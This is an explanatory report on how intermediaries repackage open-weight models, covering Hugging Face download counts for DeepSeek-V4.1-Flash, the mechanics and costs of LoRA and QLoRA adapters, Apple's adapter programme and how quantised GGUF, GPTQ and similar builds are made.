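# Adapters, Quantised Builds and Other Layers Between Open AI Models and Their Users

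## Open-weight models and the people who repackage them

An open-weight model is an AI model with publicly downloadable weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Other people publish new versions, called derivatives, which they make by training the model further, compressing it, combining it with other models or converting it to another file format. Intermediaries are the people and organisations that modify, repackage, distribute or host a model someone else trained. Many users get open models from an intermediary rather than from the developer.

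### One model, two download counts

Hugging Face is the largest hub, a public site that stores and distributes models. On 28 October 2026, its trending list (Hugging Face, *Models*) included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, an eleven-day-old update from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own repository (its folder of files on the hub) had about 117,000 downloads. ISTA-DASLab, a research lab at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, had published a quantised build of the same model, which stores the weights with fewer bits each so that it needs less memory. That build had about 1.38 million downloads, nearly twelve times as many as the original, although DeepSeek's repository had about eight times as many likes.

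The hub counts downloads from the two repositories by different rules, so the twelve-to-one ratio is not a ratio of people. According to an October 2024 version of Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, a download is any request for one of a few chosen files. By default that file is config.json, a short settings file, so downloading a model with dozens of weight files counts only once. The Austrian build uses GGUF, a format that packs everything a program needs to run the model into self-contained files, and the hub counts every GGUF file downloaded. Hugging Face acknowledges that this overcounts people who copy a whole repository, but says most people download a single file.

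That defence works for small models, but publishers often cut a very large GGUF into parts, and a user needs all of them. In *DeepSeek V4 Flash GGUF*, the quantiser bartowski split a build of an earlier and smaller DeepSeek model into four parts, so one complete download would count as four under the published rule.

ISTA-DASLab probably split its build too. The trending list showed the build with 197 billion parameters (individual weights), but the whole model has about 750 billion, and quantising shrinks weights without removing any. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, lists 196.6 billion parameters for one component of the model, a lookup table called Engram. The hub most likely took its figure from the part of the build that contains this table. If each user had to fetch twelve parts, the gap between the two repositories would disappear.

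Other features of the counter blur the picture further:

- It includes HEAD requests, which ask for a file's details without fetching the file, so software that merely checks for an update can raise the total.
- It covers the last 30 days, as a reply in the forum thread *Model download statistics* explains. For a model eleven days old that is its whole life, but for older models it is not.
- It has no published rule for grouping one person's requests. For datasets there is such a rule: Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* treats everything that one internet address fetches within five minutes as one download.
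- The separate all-time totals can fall. In June 2026 a user reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that one model had lost 1.7 million downloads in five days, and Hugging Face's staff called it a known issue.

Other pairs on the same list provide a little more evidence. A developer called XHToken published both the original and the GGUF of a small model, Spark-X2.6-4B, and the GGUF had 147,000 downloads against about 8,000 for the original. A model that small has little need to be split, so the lead probably reflects real demand for files that run on ordinary machines (or automated requests for them). No outside intermediary was involved. For Qwen3.8-27B, a popular model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the original led, with 7.5 million downloads in its developer's repository against 1.7 million for the one modified build of it on the list.

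The DeepSeek comparison shows only that, within eleven days, a build DeepSeek did not make was drawing heavy traffic, quite possibly more than the original. It doesn't measure how many people downloaded either version, or how many of them ran it. It also leaves out everyone who uses the model on someone else's machine. A company might download DeepSeek's files once and use them to serve a million customers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly text requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies running models. Hardly any of those requests would add to the hub's download count.

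### Weights, training and fine-tuning

To run a language model, a program cuts the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies those numbers by large tables of weights, layer after layer. This produces a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, and its files take up about 511 GB on disk.

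Training sets the weights. They begin as random numbers. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the probabilities it produces with the token that really came next, and computes a loss, *L*, which is large when the right token got a low probability. It then works out, for each weight *w*, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

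*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. Developers repeat the step over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. This refusal behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not in a separate file.

Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as the original training, but starts from finished weights and uses a much smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand of a company's support conversations. The fine-tuner needs the weights but not the original training data, and far less computing power than the developer used. An adapter stores the learned changes in a small separate file and leaves the base model unchanged. Since every behaviour is in the weights, fine-tuning can teach a model to stop refusing requests through the same mechanism that teaches it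 to draft better support replies.

### What a download allows

The alternative to downloading a model is an API, an interface through which a customer sends text to the developer's machines and gets text back, usually for a fee. The weights stay on those machines. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that this arrangement lets the operator monitor requests, limit their rate, check who is asking and block a user at any time. The operator can also replace the model.

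DeepSeek (2026) announced on 10 September that from 14 September it would send every API request for V4-Pro, its larger model, to V4.1-Flash until a new Pro model arrived. The company argued that V4.1-Flash was better and cheaper, and it may well have been. Still, customers who had tuned a product around V4-Pro had only four days' notice. V4-Pro's weights were also on Hugging Face, and anyone who had downloaded them could keep using them indefinitely.

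People who download a model can stay on one version, fine-tune it, and keep their prompts private from outside companies. Solaiman and colleagues count all of these as benefits of running a model locally, but they point out that the same privacy protects a malicious user who adapts the model to produce harmful material.

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access, since a model may be free to download but require hardware that most people can't afford. For the original files of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, vLLM recommends at least 614 GB of graphics memory, which a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips can supply. At the price Solaiman and colleagues gave in 2025, about $32,000 a chip, the chips alone would cost about $256,000. Unsloth, a company that publishes quantised builds, reports in its guide *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that its smallest version can run on a machine with 128 GB of memory,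 such as a high-end MacBook. For most individuals, it is therefore the quantiser who made the model usable.

### Open weights and open source

Open weights and open source are different things. Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. For AI, the definition in *ATO 2026* (2026), a page from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard, requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system. Studying a model is hard with the weights alone, because nobody can tell from half a trillion numbers which texts produced them. The definition therefore also requires a detailed account of the training data, along with the code.

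Few developers supply the data recipe that the definition asks for. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with one. However, it also describes a complete release by a Swiss public consortium, which published its weights, data and training code together.

DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, a standard open-source software licence. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* notes that the licence lets anyone download, modify and run the model. Even a licence this permissive does not make a model open source if the developer keeps the training data to itself. In that case, a fine-tuner can change the model but cannot check what went into it, and neither can anyone who builds on the fine-tuned version.

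### From developer to user

Between DeepSeek's training run and a person typing a question there may be seven or eight parties. The table follows V4.1-Flash down that chain.

| Who | In this case | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | DeepSeek | It sets the original weights and can publish new ones, but it cannot alter copies that others already hold. |
| Fine-tuner | Anyone with the files and enough computing power | They can change what the model knows, how it writes and what it refuses. |
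| Quantiser | ISTA-DASLab, Unsloth | They choose how precisely to store each weight, which affects the memory needed and, to some degree, the answers. |
| Packager | Anyone who bundles or mirrors the files | They choose the format, the default settings and the description that users read. |
| Hub | Hugging Face | It decides which files the public can find and fetch from its site. |
| Runtime developer | The makers of vLLM or llama.cpp | They decide how the software turns a prompt into the model's input and its output into text. |
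| Hosting service | A company that sells access | It chooses which version runs behind a given name, and what filters surround it. |
| Deployer | A business with a chatbot | It writes the standing instructions and connects the model to tools and data. |
| User | The person asking | They choose the prompt and any settings that the deployer leaves open. |

In practice, some of the parties in the table may be absent, and one party may fill several roles. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, made a quantised build of DeepSeek's earlier V4-Flash and published it on the page *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-NVFP4*. It also hosts a version of that model under its own trial terms, on the page *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*. NVIDIA states on both pages that it neither owns nor developed the model.

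Some intermediaries don't change the weights. A package called *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* directs users to quantised files made by the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, and to a mirror of them on ModelScope, another hub. The package's publishers describe the mirror as identical byte for byte. They act as intermediaries because they choose which build their readers see and how those readers set it up.

A model can also behave differently when its weights are unchanged. V4.1-Flash has a setting for how long it reasons before it answers, from 1 to 100. On DeepSeek's API, the option "high" means 75, but the vLLM project warns that in its software "high" means 50. A developer who moves a product from the API to a private server running vLLM can therefore keep the same weights and the same wording of the request, and still get a model that reasons for less time.

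### Three kinds of control

People who argue over who controls an open model may mean any of three powers: the power to change how it behaves by altering its weights or the software and instructions around them, the power to decide who runs it, or the power to see how it is used. A developer that offers a model only through its own API holds all three, which makes them easy to treat as one. Once the model is released, different parties can hold different powers.

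Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can change it. DeepSeek improved V4.1-Flash on 17 October with new weights and the same architecture, but the September files remain available, and the vLLM project suggests them to anyone who wants to reproduce earlier results. A quantised build of the September version doesn't include the new weights until its maker produces another build. If the update had fixed a dangerous flaw, the fix would have reached users only as fast as each intermediary chose to pass it on. Changes made by other people also spread through copies. The October list included two builds of the new model with "abliterated" and "uncensored" in their names, hobbyists' terms for a model whose refusals someone has removed. The first had about 27,000 downloads.

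Control over who runs a model is partly legal and partly practical. The MIT licence lets nearly anyone run a model. A stricter licence could forbid certain users, but nothing technical would stop them from running a copy on a private disk. Hugging Face can take down a repository but not the copies that people have already made. Hosting services have much more control because they can refuse a customer or close an account, and the price of hardware pushes many users towards them.

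The ability to see how a model is used mostly shrinks as the model passes from developer to user. A hub can record requests for files, but not what anyone later types into the model. Organisations on a paid plan can use Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* to track downloads of what they publish themselves, so DeepSeek's figures would leave out the 1.38 million downloads of ISTA-DASLab's build. When a person runs the model at home, nobody else needs to see how it is used. If they use a hosting service instead, the host can see their prompts but the developer can't.

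An intermediary can therefore hold one of these powers without the others. A great many people may have received V4.1-Flash in a form that ISTA-DASLab changed, but the lab cannot stop them from running it or see what they ask. A hosting service that never changes the weights can do both for its own customers. Which of these powers move when a model passes through intermediaries, and to whom?

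## Adapters: small files that change a model's behaviour

An adapter is a small file of learned changes that works only together with its base model. It is usually the cheapest way to alter an open-weight model through training. It is also the easiest kind of change to share, because the file can be hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the model.

Suppose a company wants an open model to answer customers in its house style. It could write a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the software places before each customer's message. A system prompt changes no weights, but it takes up some of the limited amount of text the model can read at once. A full fine-tune would produce a new model as large as the original, while an adapter would hold only the learned difference. The company could also add that difference to the original model's weights and save the result as a complete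 model with no separate adapter. Practitioners call this merging the adapter, although "merging" usually means combining two or more finished models.

Early adapters were extra layers inserted between a model's existing ones. They slowed the model down because layers run one after another. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that short single requests to a small model took 21% and 30% longer with two such designs. The paper's own method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), avoids this delay and is now the most common way to make an adapter.

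### How LoRA works

A layer of a language model takes a list of numbers *x* and multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W*. Full fine-tuning replaces *W* with *W* + Δ*W*, where Δ*W* is a table of changes as big as *W* itself. LoRA freezes *W* and writes the change as the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

*h* = *Wx* + (*α*/*r*)*BAx*

Here *h* is the layer's output and *r*, the rank, is a small number the fine-tuner chooses. If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *A* is *r* by *k* and *B* is *d* by *r*. *A* reduces the *k* numbers of the input to *r*, and *B* expands those *r* numbers to the *d* numbers of the output. The update can therefore respond to only *r* combinations of the input and change the output in only *r* directions, which is what "low rank" means. The constant *α* sets how strongly the adapter acts. Dividing it by *r* keeps the early updates about the same size at any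 rank, so a fine-tuner who changes the rank can usually keep the same learning rate (the size of each training step).

Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*. Their product is zero, so at first the model behaves exactly like the base model. Training then proceeds as usual, but updates only *A* and *B*.

A full update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would hold 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, *A* and *B* hold 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the full update. Doubling the rank doubles the adapter's size, and at rank 2,048 the adapter would be as large as the full update.

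LoRA saves memory during training, even though the whole base model must still be in memory, because frozen weights don't need the extra data that training normally stores for each weight. This data includes the gradient, which records how the loss would change if the weight moved, and two running averages kept by the usual optimiser (the routine that decides each step). With two bytes each for the weight and its gradient, and four for each average, a trained weight takes 12 bytes, compared with two for a frozen one. The 12-byte figure is consistent with the more than 780 GB that *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) gave for fully fine-tuning a model with 65 billion weights. In a run on a model of about 7 billion weights, *BQ-LoRA* (2026) measured 77 MB of optimiser data for 10 million trained numbers. Training all of that model's weights would require roughly 60 GB of optimiser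 data.

The saving in computation is smaller. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, counts the multiplications for a square matrix with *N* rows. For each token, full fine-tuning takes *N*² multiplications to compute the output, *N*² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and *N*² to work out the change to *W*. LoRA skips the last of these and adds 6*Nr* for its own two matrices. For the 4,096-row example at rank 16, LoRA takes 33.9 million multiplications per token, about two thirds of the 50.3 million that full fine-tuning takes.

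### QLoRA

LoRA removes the gradients and averages, so the frozen base takes up most of the memory still in use. QLoRA, from Dettmers and colleagues, also shrinks the base by quantising it to 4 bits per weight before training starts.

QLoRA stores the model's weights in 4 bits, but expands each matrix to 16 bits whenever the program needs to multiply with it. During training, the error passes back through the expanded weights to the adapter, which stays at 16 bits throughout. QLoRA updates only the adapter and leaves the 4-bit weights unchanged. Ordinary training would not work on those weights, because a single training step is usually much smaller than the gap between one 4-bit value and the next.

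Dettmers and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-weight model from more than 780 GB to under 48 GB, which fits on one professional graphics card. For a 7-billion-weight model, the quantised base took about 5 GB and the adapter 26 MB, so there was little reason to keep the adapter small. They found that adapters on only two of the attention matrices (the parts of each layer that relate tokens to one another) did not perform as well as full fine-tuning, but adapters on every layer's matrices did.

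More recent measurements also show that quantising the base model reduces accuracy only slightly. *AQLoRA* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an older Alibaba model, with both plain LoRA and QLoRA. Plain LoRA peaked at 19.06 GiB of memory and averaged 89.0% accuracy, while QLoRA peaked at 10.04 GiB and averaged 88.8%. These memory figures depend on the training setup. *BQ-LoRA* recorded 14.26 GB for QLoRA on the same model when training on four passages of 1,024 tokens at a time.

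Loading a model can need more memory than training it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 30-billion-weight model that takes up about 18 GB once quantised. The program makes the 4-bit version from the 16-bit files as it loads them, which briefly needs about 80 GB of disk space and ordinary memory.

### What it costs to modify a current model

The table compares the three methods for a model the size of Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 27 billion weights.

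| Method | What training changes | Graphics memory | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All 27 billion weights | Roughly 216 to 324 GB | $1.65 |
| LoRA | An adapter on a 16-bit base | About 56 GB | $1.50 |
| QLoRA | An adapter on a 4-bit base | About 24 GB | No separate price |

The figures for full fine-tuning are estimates. At twelve bytes per weight, a 27-billion-weight model needs 324 GB. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) allows 560 GB or more for a 70-billion-weight model. That is at least eight bytes per weight, or 216 GB for a 27-billion-weight model. Either amount needs several large cards. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tune Qwen3.8-27B* uses eight 80 GB cards.

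For LoRA, the base model's 16-bit weights alone take up 54 GB. Unsloth's *Qwen3.5ファインチューニングガイド*, a Japanese guide to an earlier Qwen model of the same size, lists 56 GB, and Yotta Labs (2026), a computing company, puts the newer model on an 80 GB card. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Fine-tuning Guide* lists only "more than 36 GB" for LoRA. Since 36 GB is too little for ordinary 16-bit LoRA with the whole base model on the card, Unsloth may have assumed a base stored at lower precision. The same guide lists 24 GB for QLoRA, the capacity of a high-end gaming card, and Unsloth also offers free online notebooks for the job.

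In July 2026, CostBench's *All Together AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing* listed the prices of Together AI, which rents out fine-tuning, for models of 17 to 69 billion weights. At those prices, one pass over 5,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would cost the company with the house style $7.50 with LoRA and $8.25 with full fine-tuning. The large difference in memory matters to people who train on their own machines, but it hardly affects what a renting customer pays. Together AI charges extra to host the result, billing by the minute for a dedicated machine.

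Renting isn't always the cheapest option. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, which from 17 July charges $0.44 per million tokens to train the 8-billion-weight Qwen3-8B (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*). Huynh estimates that for small models, Tinker's price is two to four times the cost of the raw computing. Even so, the computing for a modest change to a capable open model now costs a few dollars.

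### When an adapter matches full fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the change to a model's weights needed for a new task has low rank, and in their tests LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning. Later results have been mixed, partly because many comparisons put one method at a disadvantage.

To compare LoRA with full fine-tuning fairly, Thinking Machines varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems, provided the adapters covered all the layers. It fell behind when the data held more information than the adapter could store, and sometimes when training processed many examples at once. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

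Even a rank-1 adapter was enough for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and learns from whether its answers were right. Each attempt teaches the model roughly one bit, so training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yields at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has room for more than that, since it holds 3 million numbers.

Baseten (2025), a hosting company, found the same capacity limit when it trained models to write clinical notes. At 30,000 examples, adapters of rank 8 and above performed about as well as full fine-tuning, while those of ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind.

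The learning rate probably explains some of LoRA's poor results. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) trained a tiny model, with 60 million weights, to turn questions into database queries. Full fine-tuning got 71.2% of the queries exactly right, against 59.6% for rank-16 LoRA. However, every configuration used the same learning rate, so LoRA may well have trained too slowly. QLoRA scored 53.2% with a smaller adapter, but plain LoRA at rank 8 scored 53.4%, so quantising the base model does not appear to have reduced accuracy.

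Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared adapters with full fine-tuning by training 400-million-weight models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning scored two to three percentage points higher. The gap closed for the one model where they chose both learning rates by the same search. Newer variants of LoRA don't seem to add much either. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), their scores on mathematics and coding were within about two percentage points of the plain version's.

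*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at training models to follow flowcharts, such as the steps of booking a trip. The learning rate doesn't explain the gap, because LoRA's was ten times the one for full fine-tuning, in line with Thinking Machines' advice. Another AI model scored 200 test conversations per condition from 1 to 5. On travel booking, full fine-tuning scored 4.11 for task success and LoRA scored between 2.10 and 2.54, with the worst score at the highest rank, 128. The LoRA models nearly always finished the conversation, but they skipped decisions or ended too soon. On insurance claims, a flowchart with 55 steps, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 and LoRA at most 2.10. The gap in task success was much smaller on technical support for Zoom, at 4.50 against 4.14. A second AI judge also favoured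 full fine-tuning in every comparison, but by smaller margins.

Thinking Machines judged its supervised experiments by loss, not by what the models wrote. In the travel experiment, LoRA reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning on conversations it had not seen (0.81 against 0.89) but followed the procedure less well. An adapter can evidently learn how such conversations sound without learning what to do next. For the same reason, the nearly equal training losses in NVIDIA's two runs on Qwen3.8-27B (1.79 for full fine-tuning and 1.81 for LoRA) are weak evidence that the two models would behave alike.

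Dennis and colleagues attribute the failure to the structure of the full update. They found that even the best rank-128 approximation would capture only 43% to 51% of it, measured by the sum of its squared changes. I don't think this proves their explanation, because it describes only the solution that full fine-tuning happened to find.

 

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) showed that LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model's weights in structurally different ways. Alderete and colleagues note that this happened even on tasks where both methods reached similar accuracy. A task can therefore have a good low-rank solution that is very different from the full fine-tuning update. An adapter is a reasonable default for style, format and classification. For long procedures with many branches, the fine-tuner should test the model's behaviour rather than rely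 on its loss.

### What a separate file permits

Because an adapter is stored separately from the base model, a program can swap one adapter for another by subtracting the first update from the weights and adding the second. Alternatively, it can leave the weights unchanged and compute the adapter's contribution alongside them. Storing adapters separately also saves space. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3, at 350 GB each, would need about 35 TB, while one base model with a hundred 35 MB adapters would need about 354 GB.

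The same arrangement lets a hosting service run many customers' versions at once. Programs such as vLLM keep the base and the adapters separate in memory. When several customers' requests arrive together, the program computes *Wx* for all of them in one batch and then adds each customer's *BAx*. Training can share machines in a similar way, and The Decoder reports that Tinker uses LoRA for this reason. Two customers of the same service may therefore get very different behaviour from one copy of the base, so knowing which base a service runs is not enough to know how it will respond.

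People can also stack adapters by adding several updates to the same weights, perhaps one for legal vocabulary and one for a friendly tone. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reviews a family of methods for mixing them. The updates can always be added together, but each adapter was trained without the other, so the two may interfere, and the combination may not have been tested before.

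A fine-tuner can publish an adapter without republishing the model it changes. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes the growing number of ready-made adapters on Hugging Face and Civitai. Civitai is a hub best known for image models, and some adapters there are made for generating images of real people. Anyone who downloads an adapter can get the base model from its developer, compare answers with the adapter on and off, and see which matrices it modifies.

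### Folding an adapter into the weights

Adding the update to *W* and saving the result produces a model that runs as fast as the base and works in any program that can run the base. But the file is full-sized again, the user can no longer switch the change off, and a server can no longer share one copy of the base between this version and others.

The new file also doesn't show what changed. Someone who knows which model was the base and has its exact original weights can subtract them to recover the update, apart from small rounding errors. The update's low rank would suggest that LoRA produced it. Recovery is much harder if someone has since quantised the new model or trained it further.

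QLoRA trains an adapter on a 4-bit base whose weights differ slightly from the originals, which complicates merging. Merging the adapter into the 16-bit original combines it with weights it wasn't trained on. Merging it into the expanded 4-bit weights matches the training but keeps their rounding errors, and quantising the result again rounds the learned changes too. Hobbyists commonly train on a 4-bit build and then export the result. Unsloth suggests doing this with Qwen3.8-27B, exporting to formats such as GGUF.

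Labels on Hugging Face don't always show how a model was made. The hub's diagram of related models lists maghrane's *Qwen-0.8B-unsloth* under "Adapter", but the model's page lists a file with 0.8 billion parameters, the size of a complete small model. Perhaps its maker trained an adapter, merged it into the base model and left the old label in place.

### Apple's adapters

Anyone who has an open-weight base model can train and share an adapter for it without the developer's approval. Apple let app developers train adapters for the language model built into its devices, but under much tighter control. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, developers had to join its paid programme and accept its terms before they could download the training tools. They could then train and test adapters, but needed a further permission from Apple, called an entitlement, to include one in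 a released app.

Each adapter took up about 160 MB and worked with only one version of Apple's model. An app whose users had different versions of the operating system could need a separately trained adapter for each. The tutorial *Training Custom Adapters* explains that a mismatched adapter produces an error and does not load.

Apple has since ended the arrangement. In June 2026 a developer asked on its forum for tools that would work with the next operating systems, and was told in the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27. Apple's download page now lists version 26.0.0 of the tools as the last release and as incompatible with iOS 27, macOS 27 and later. An app's adapter therefore stops working when the phone's owner updates to iOS 27.

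Apple offers developers a newer built-in model and, in *Foundation Models updates*, advises them to test their prompts again. Apps can also use other models, and Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* lists Claude and Gemini among them. A developer could probably run an open-weight model with its own adapter on the phone this way. But the app would have to supply the base model too, which can take up gigabytes even for a small model, whereas the adapter alone took 160 MB.

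### Hard cases

An adapter can't produce text on its own, so it isn't a model in the everyday sense. It is still a derivative, since someone made it from a base model and published it. To learn how it behaves, an evaluator has to test it together with the base at a stated strength *α*, because setting *α* to zero gives back the base.

The definition requires an adapter to be small, which excludes a file containing the complete difference between a full fine-tune and its base. That file would also be useless alone, but it would be as large as the model and so no easier to store or share. Prefix tuning is harder to classify because it changes no weights. It learns a set of numbers that the software places ahead of the user's text, much like a system prompt that no one can read. The result is still a small learned file that depends on its base, so it fits the definition.

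An adapter trained on the September version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would still fit the October update, because every matrix has the same shape. Software that checks only the shapes would load it without a warning, and only testing would show whether it worked well. Apple's version check at least reveals when an adapter and its base model don't match.

If a developer withdraws the base model, people who already have a copy can keep using their adapters. New users could get an adapter but not the model it modifies, unless someone else had kept a copy of the base online. A version with the adapter merged into the base would not have this problem.

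The behaviour of a model with an adapter may have no clear author. Suppose an adapter trained only on English support conversations also changes how a model answers in French. Neither the fine-tuner, who set the tone, nor the developer, who trained the model in French, chose that result. Comparing answers with the adapter on and off shows its effect on that base model, though the same adapter might have a different effect on another.

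No share of a word the model produces belongs to the adapter alone, even though LoRA computes each layer's output as the base's part plus the adapter's part. The next layer receives only the sum and transforms it in ways that don't treat the two parts separately. It makes more sense to ask what each person chose and could have tested. The developer could test the base, and the fine-tuner could test the adapter on that base. If a hosting service stacks that adapter with another, only the service can test what its customers will get.

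## Quantised builds: smaller copies that run on ordinary hardware

Someone using an adapter still needs enough memory for the whole base model. Quantisation reduces that memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. A full-precision original usually uses 16 bits per weight, while a typical quantised build uses four or five. The build keeps the same layers and the same number of weights. Making one can take a few minutes on an ordinary computer.

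Distillation, pruning and file compression are other ways to make models smaller. Distillation trains a new, smaller model to imitate a larger one. Pruning removes weights or whole layers. File compression, as in a zip archive, loses nothing, but a program must restore the full-sized weights before running the model. Quantisation permanently discards some detail, but keeps the weights small in memory while the model runs. As with QLoRA, the program expands them only when it computes with them, according to Qwen's *llama.cpp*, a guide to the main runtime for GGUF files.

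### Rounding and group scales

Quantisation software splits each matrix into small groups of weights, often 32, 64 or 128, and rounds each group separately. Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45. Four bits give 16 levels with 15 gaps between them, so the step from one level to the next is 0.75 ÷ 15 = 0.05. A weight of 0.12 lies closest to the level at 0.10. Counting from zero at −0.30, that is level 8, so the file holds the number 8. To recover the weight, the runtime computes

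*ŵ* = *s* · *q* + *m*

Here *q* is the stored number, *s* is the step (usually called the scale) and *m* is the group's minimum. The result is 0.05 × 8 − 0.30 = 0.10. No weight in this group changes by more than 0.025. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the approximation that each extra bit halves the step and cuts the average squared error to about a quarter.

Groups are small because one extreme weight widens the step for every weight in its group. If this group also contained a weight of 3.00, the step would grow to 0.22, and all the weights between −0.30 and 0.45 would share four levels.

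Each group's scale and minimum also take up space. If both are 16-bit numbers, they add 32 bits to a group of 64 weights, or half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" build uses 4.5 bits per weight. With groups of 32, it uses 5.

Many builds also keep their most sensitive parts at higher precision. An older copy of llama.cpp's *quantize* page lists Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit GGUF type, at 4.84 bits per weight on a model with 7 billion weights. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports 5.00 for the same type on models with about 3 billion. The same llama.cpp page lists Q2_K, nominally a 2-bit type, at 3.35.

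### From bits to gigabytes

The size of a build in gigabytes is roughly the number of weights in billions times the bits per weight, divided by eight. The table gives estimates for a model with 27 billion weights, such as Qwen3.8-27B.

| Version | Bits per weight | Weights alone | Machines that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 16 | 54 GB | An 80 GB data-centre card, or a Mac with 128 GB of memory |
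| 8-bit build | 8.5 | 29 GB | A 32 GB gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, with little room to spare |
| 4-bit build | 4.5 | 15 GB | A 24 GB gaming card, or more slowly a laptop with 32 GB of memory |
| 3-bit build | 3.9 | 13 GB | A 16 GB gaming card, for short conversations |

The model also needs memory for the conversation. It stores numbers for every token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. The model's page from Qwen, the Alibaba team behind it, gives the figures needed to calculate the cache's size. Only 16 of the 64 layers have a cache that grows with the text. Each of these layers stores two lists of 256 numbers for each of four "heads". At two bytes per number, this comes to 65,536 bytes per token. A conversation of 32,000 tokens therefore needs about 2 GB, which fits beside the 4-bit build on a 24 GB card. The model's full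 context of 262,144 tokens needs about 17 GB, more than the 4-bit weights.

Other designs need far more memory. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models. At its longest context, the 7-billion-weight model needs 72 GiB for its cache, compared with 17 GiB for its 16-bit weights, and quantising the weights doesn't reduce the cache. The team also measured a complete run of a 4-bit build of a model with about 37 billion weights on a Mac Studio with 128 GB of memory. The weights take up 75 GB at 16 bits, while the 4-bit build's memory use peaked at 26.5 GB. It produced about 60 tokens per second.

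Smaller weights usually also make generating text faster, because the machine has to read them from memory for each token. On a server without a graphics card, Kurt measured 2.8 tokens per second for an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits, 5.1 with Q4_K_M and 9.9 with the smallest 3-bit type. However, the 3-bit build was slower at reading a long prompt, processing 57 tokens per second against 80 for the 16-bit model.

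### How quantisers choose the values

GGUF is a file format, GPTQ and AWQ are methods of choosing the rounded values, and MXFP4 is a number format that some chips can process directly. People often discuss the four as if they were rival versions of one thing.

**GGUF k-quants.** K-quants are a family of GGUF quantisation types that includes Q4_K_M. They arrange weights in blocks of 256, divide each block into smaller groups, and save space by quantising the groups' scales too. The basic version is designed to keep each stored weight close to its original value, so it needs no sample text.

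Almost anyone can make a quantised build. Debian, a Linux distribution, supplies instructions with llama.cpp that use one command to convert the developer's files to 16-bit GGUF and another to quantise them. For a small model this takes minutes on an ordinary processor. The llama.cpp project also points to a web tool on Hugging Face that needs no installation.

A quantiser can use an importance matrix, which records how strongly different weights affect the model's output on sample text. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* describes a replacement for Salvatore Sanfilippo's 2-bit build that uses a matrix calculated from chat conversations. It reports that the matrix restored quality on tool use and instruction-following that the earlier build had lost.

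**GPTQ** is designed to preserve each layer's output rather than each weight. It runs sample text, called calibration data, through the model to record the inputs each layer receives. It then rounds the layer's weights in order, adjusting those not yet rounded to make up for each error.

Suppose two weights are both 0.12 and always receive the same input, so together they multiply it by 0.24. Rounding both to 0.10 reduces the total to 0.20. GPTQ would round the first to 0.10, add the missing 0.02 to the second, and round the resulting 0.14 to 0.15. The total is then 0.25, much closer to the original, although the second weight has changed by 0.03 instead of 0.02.

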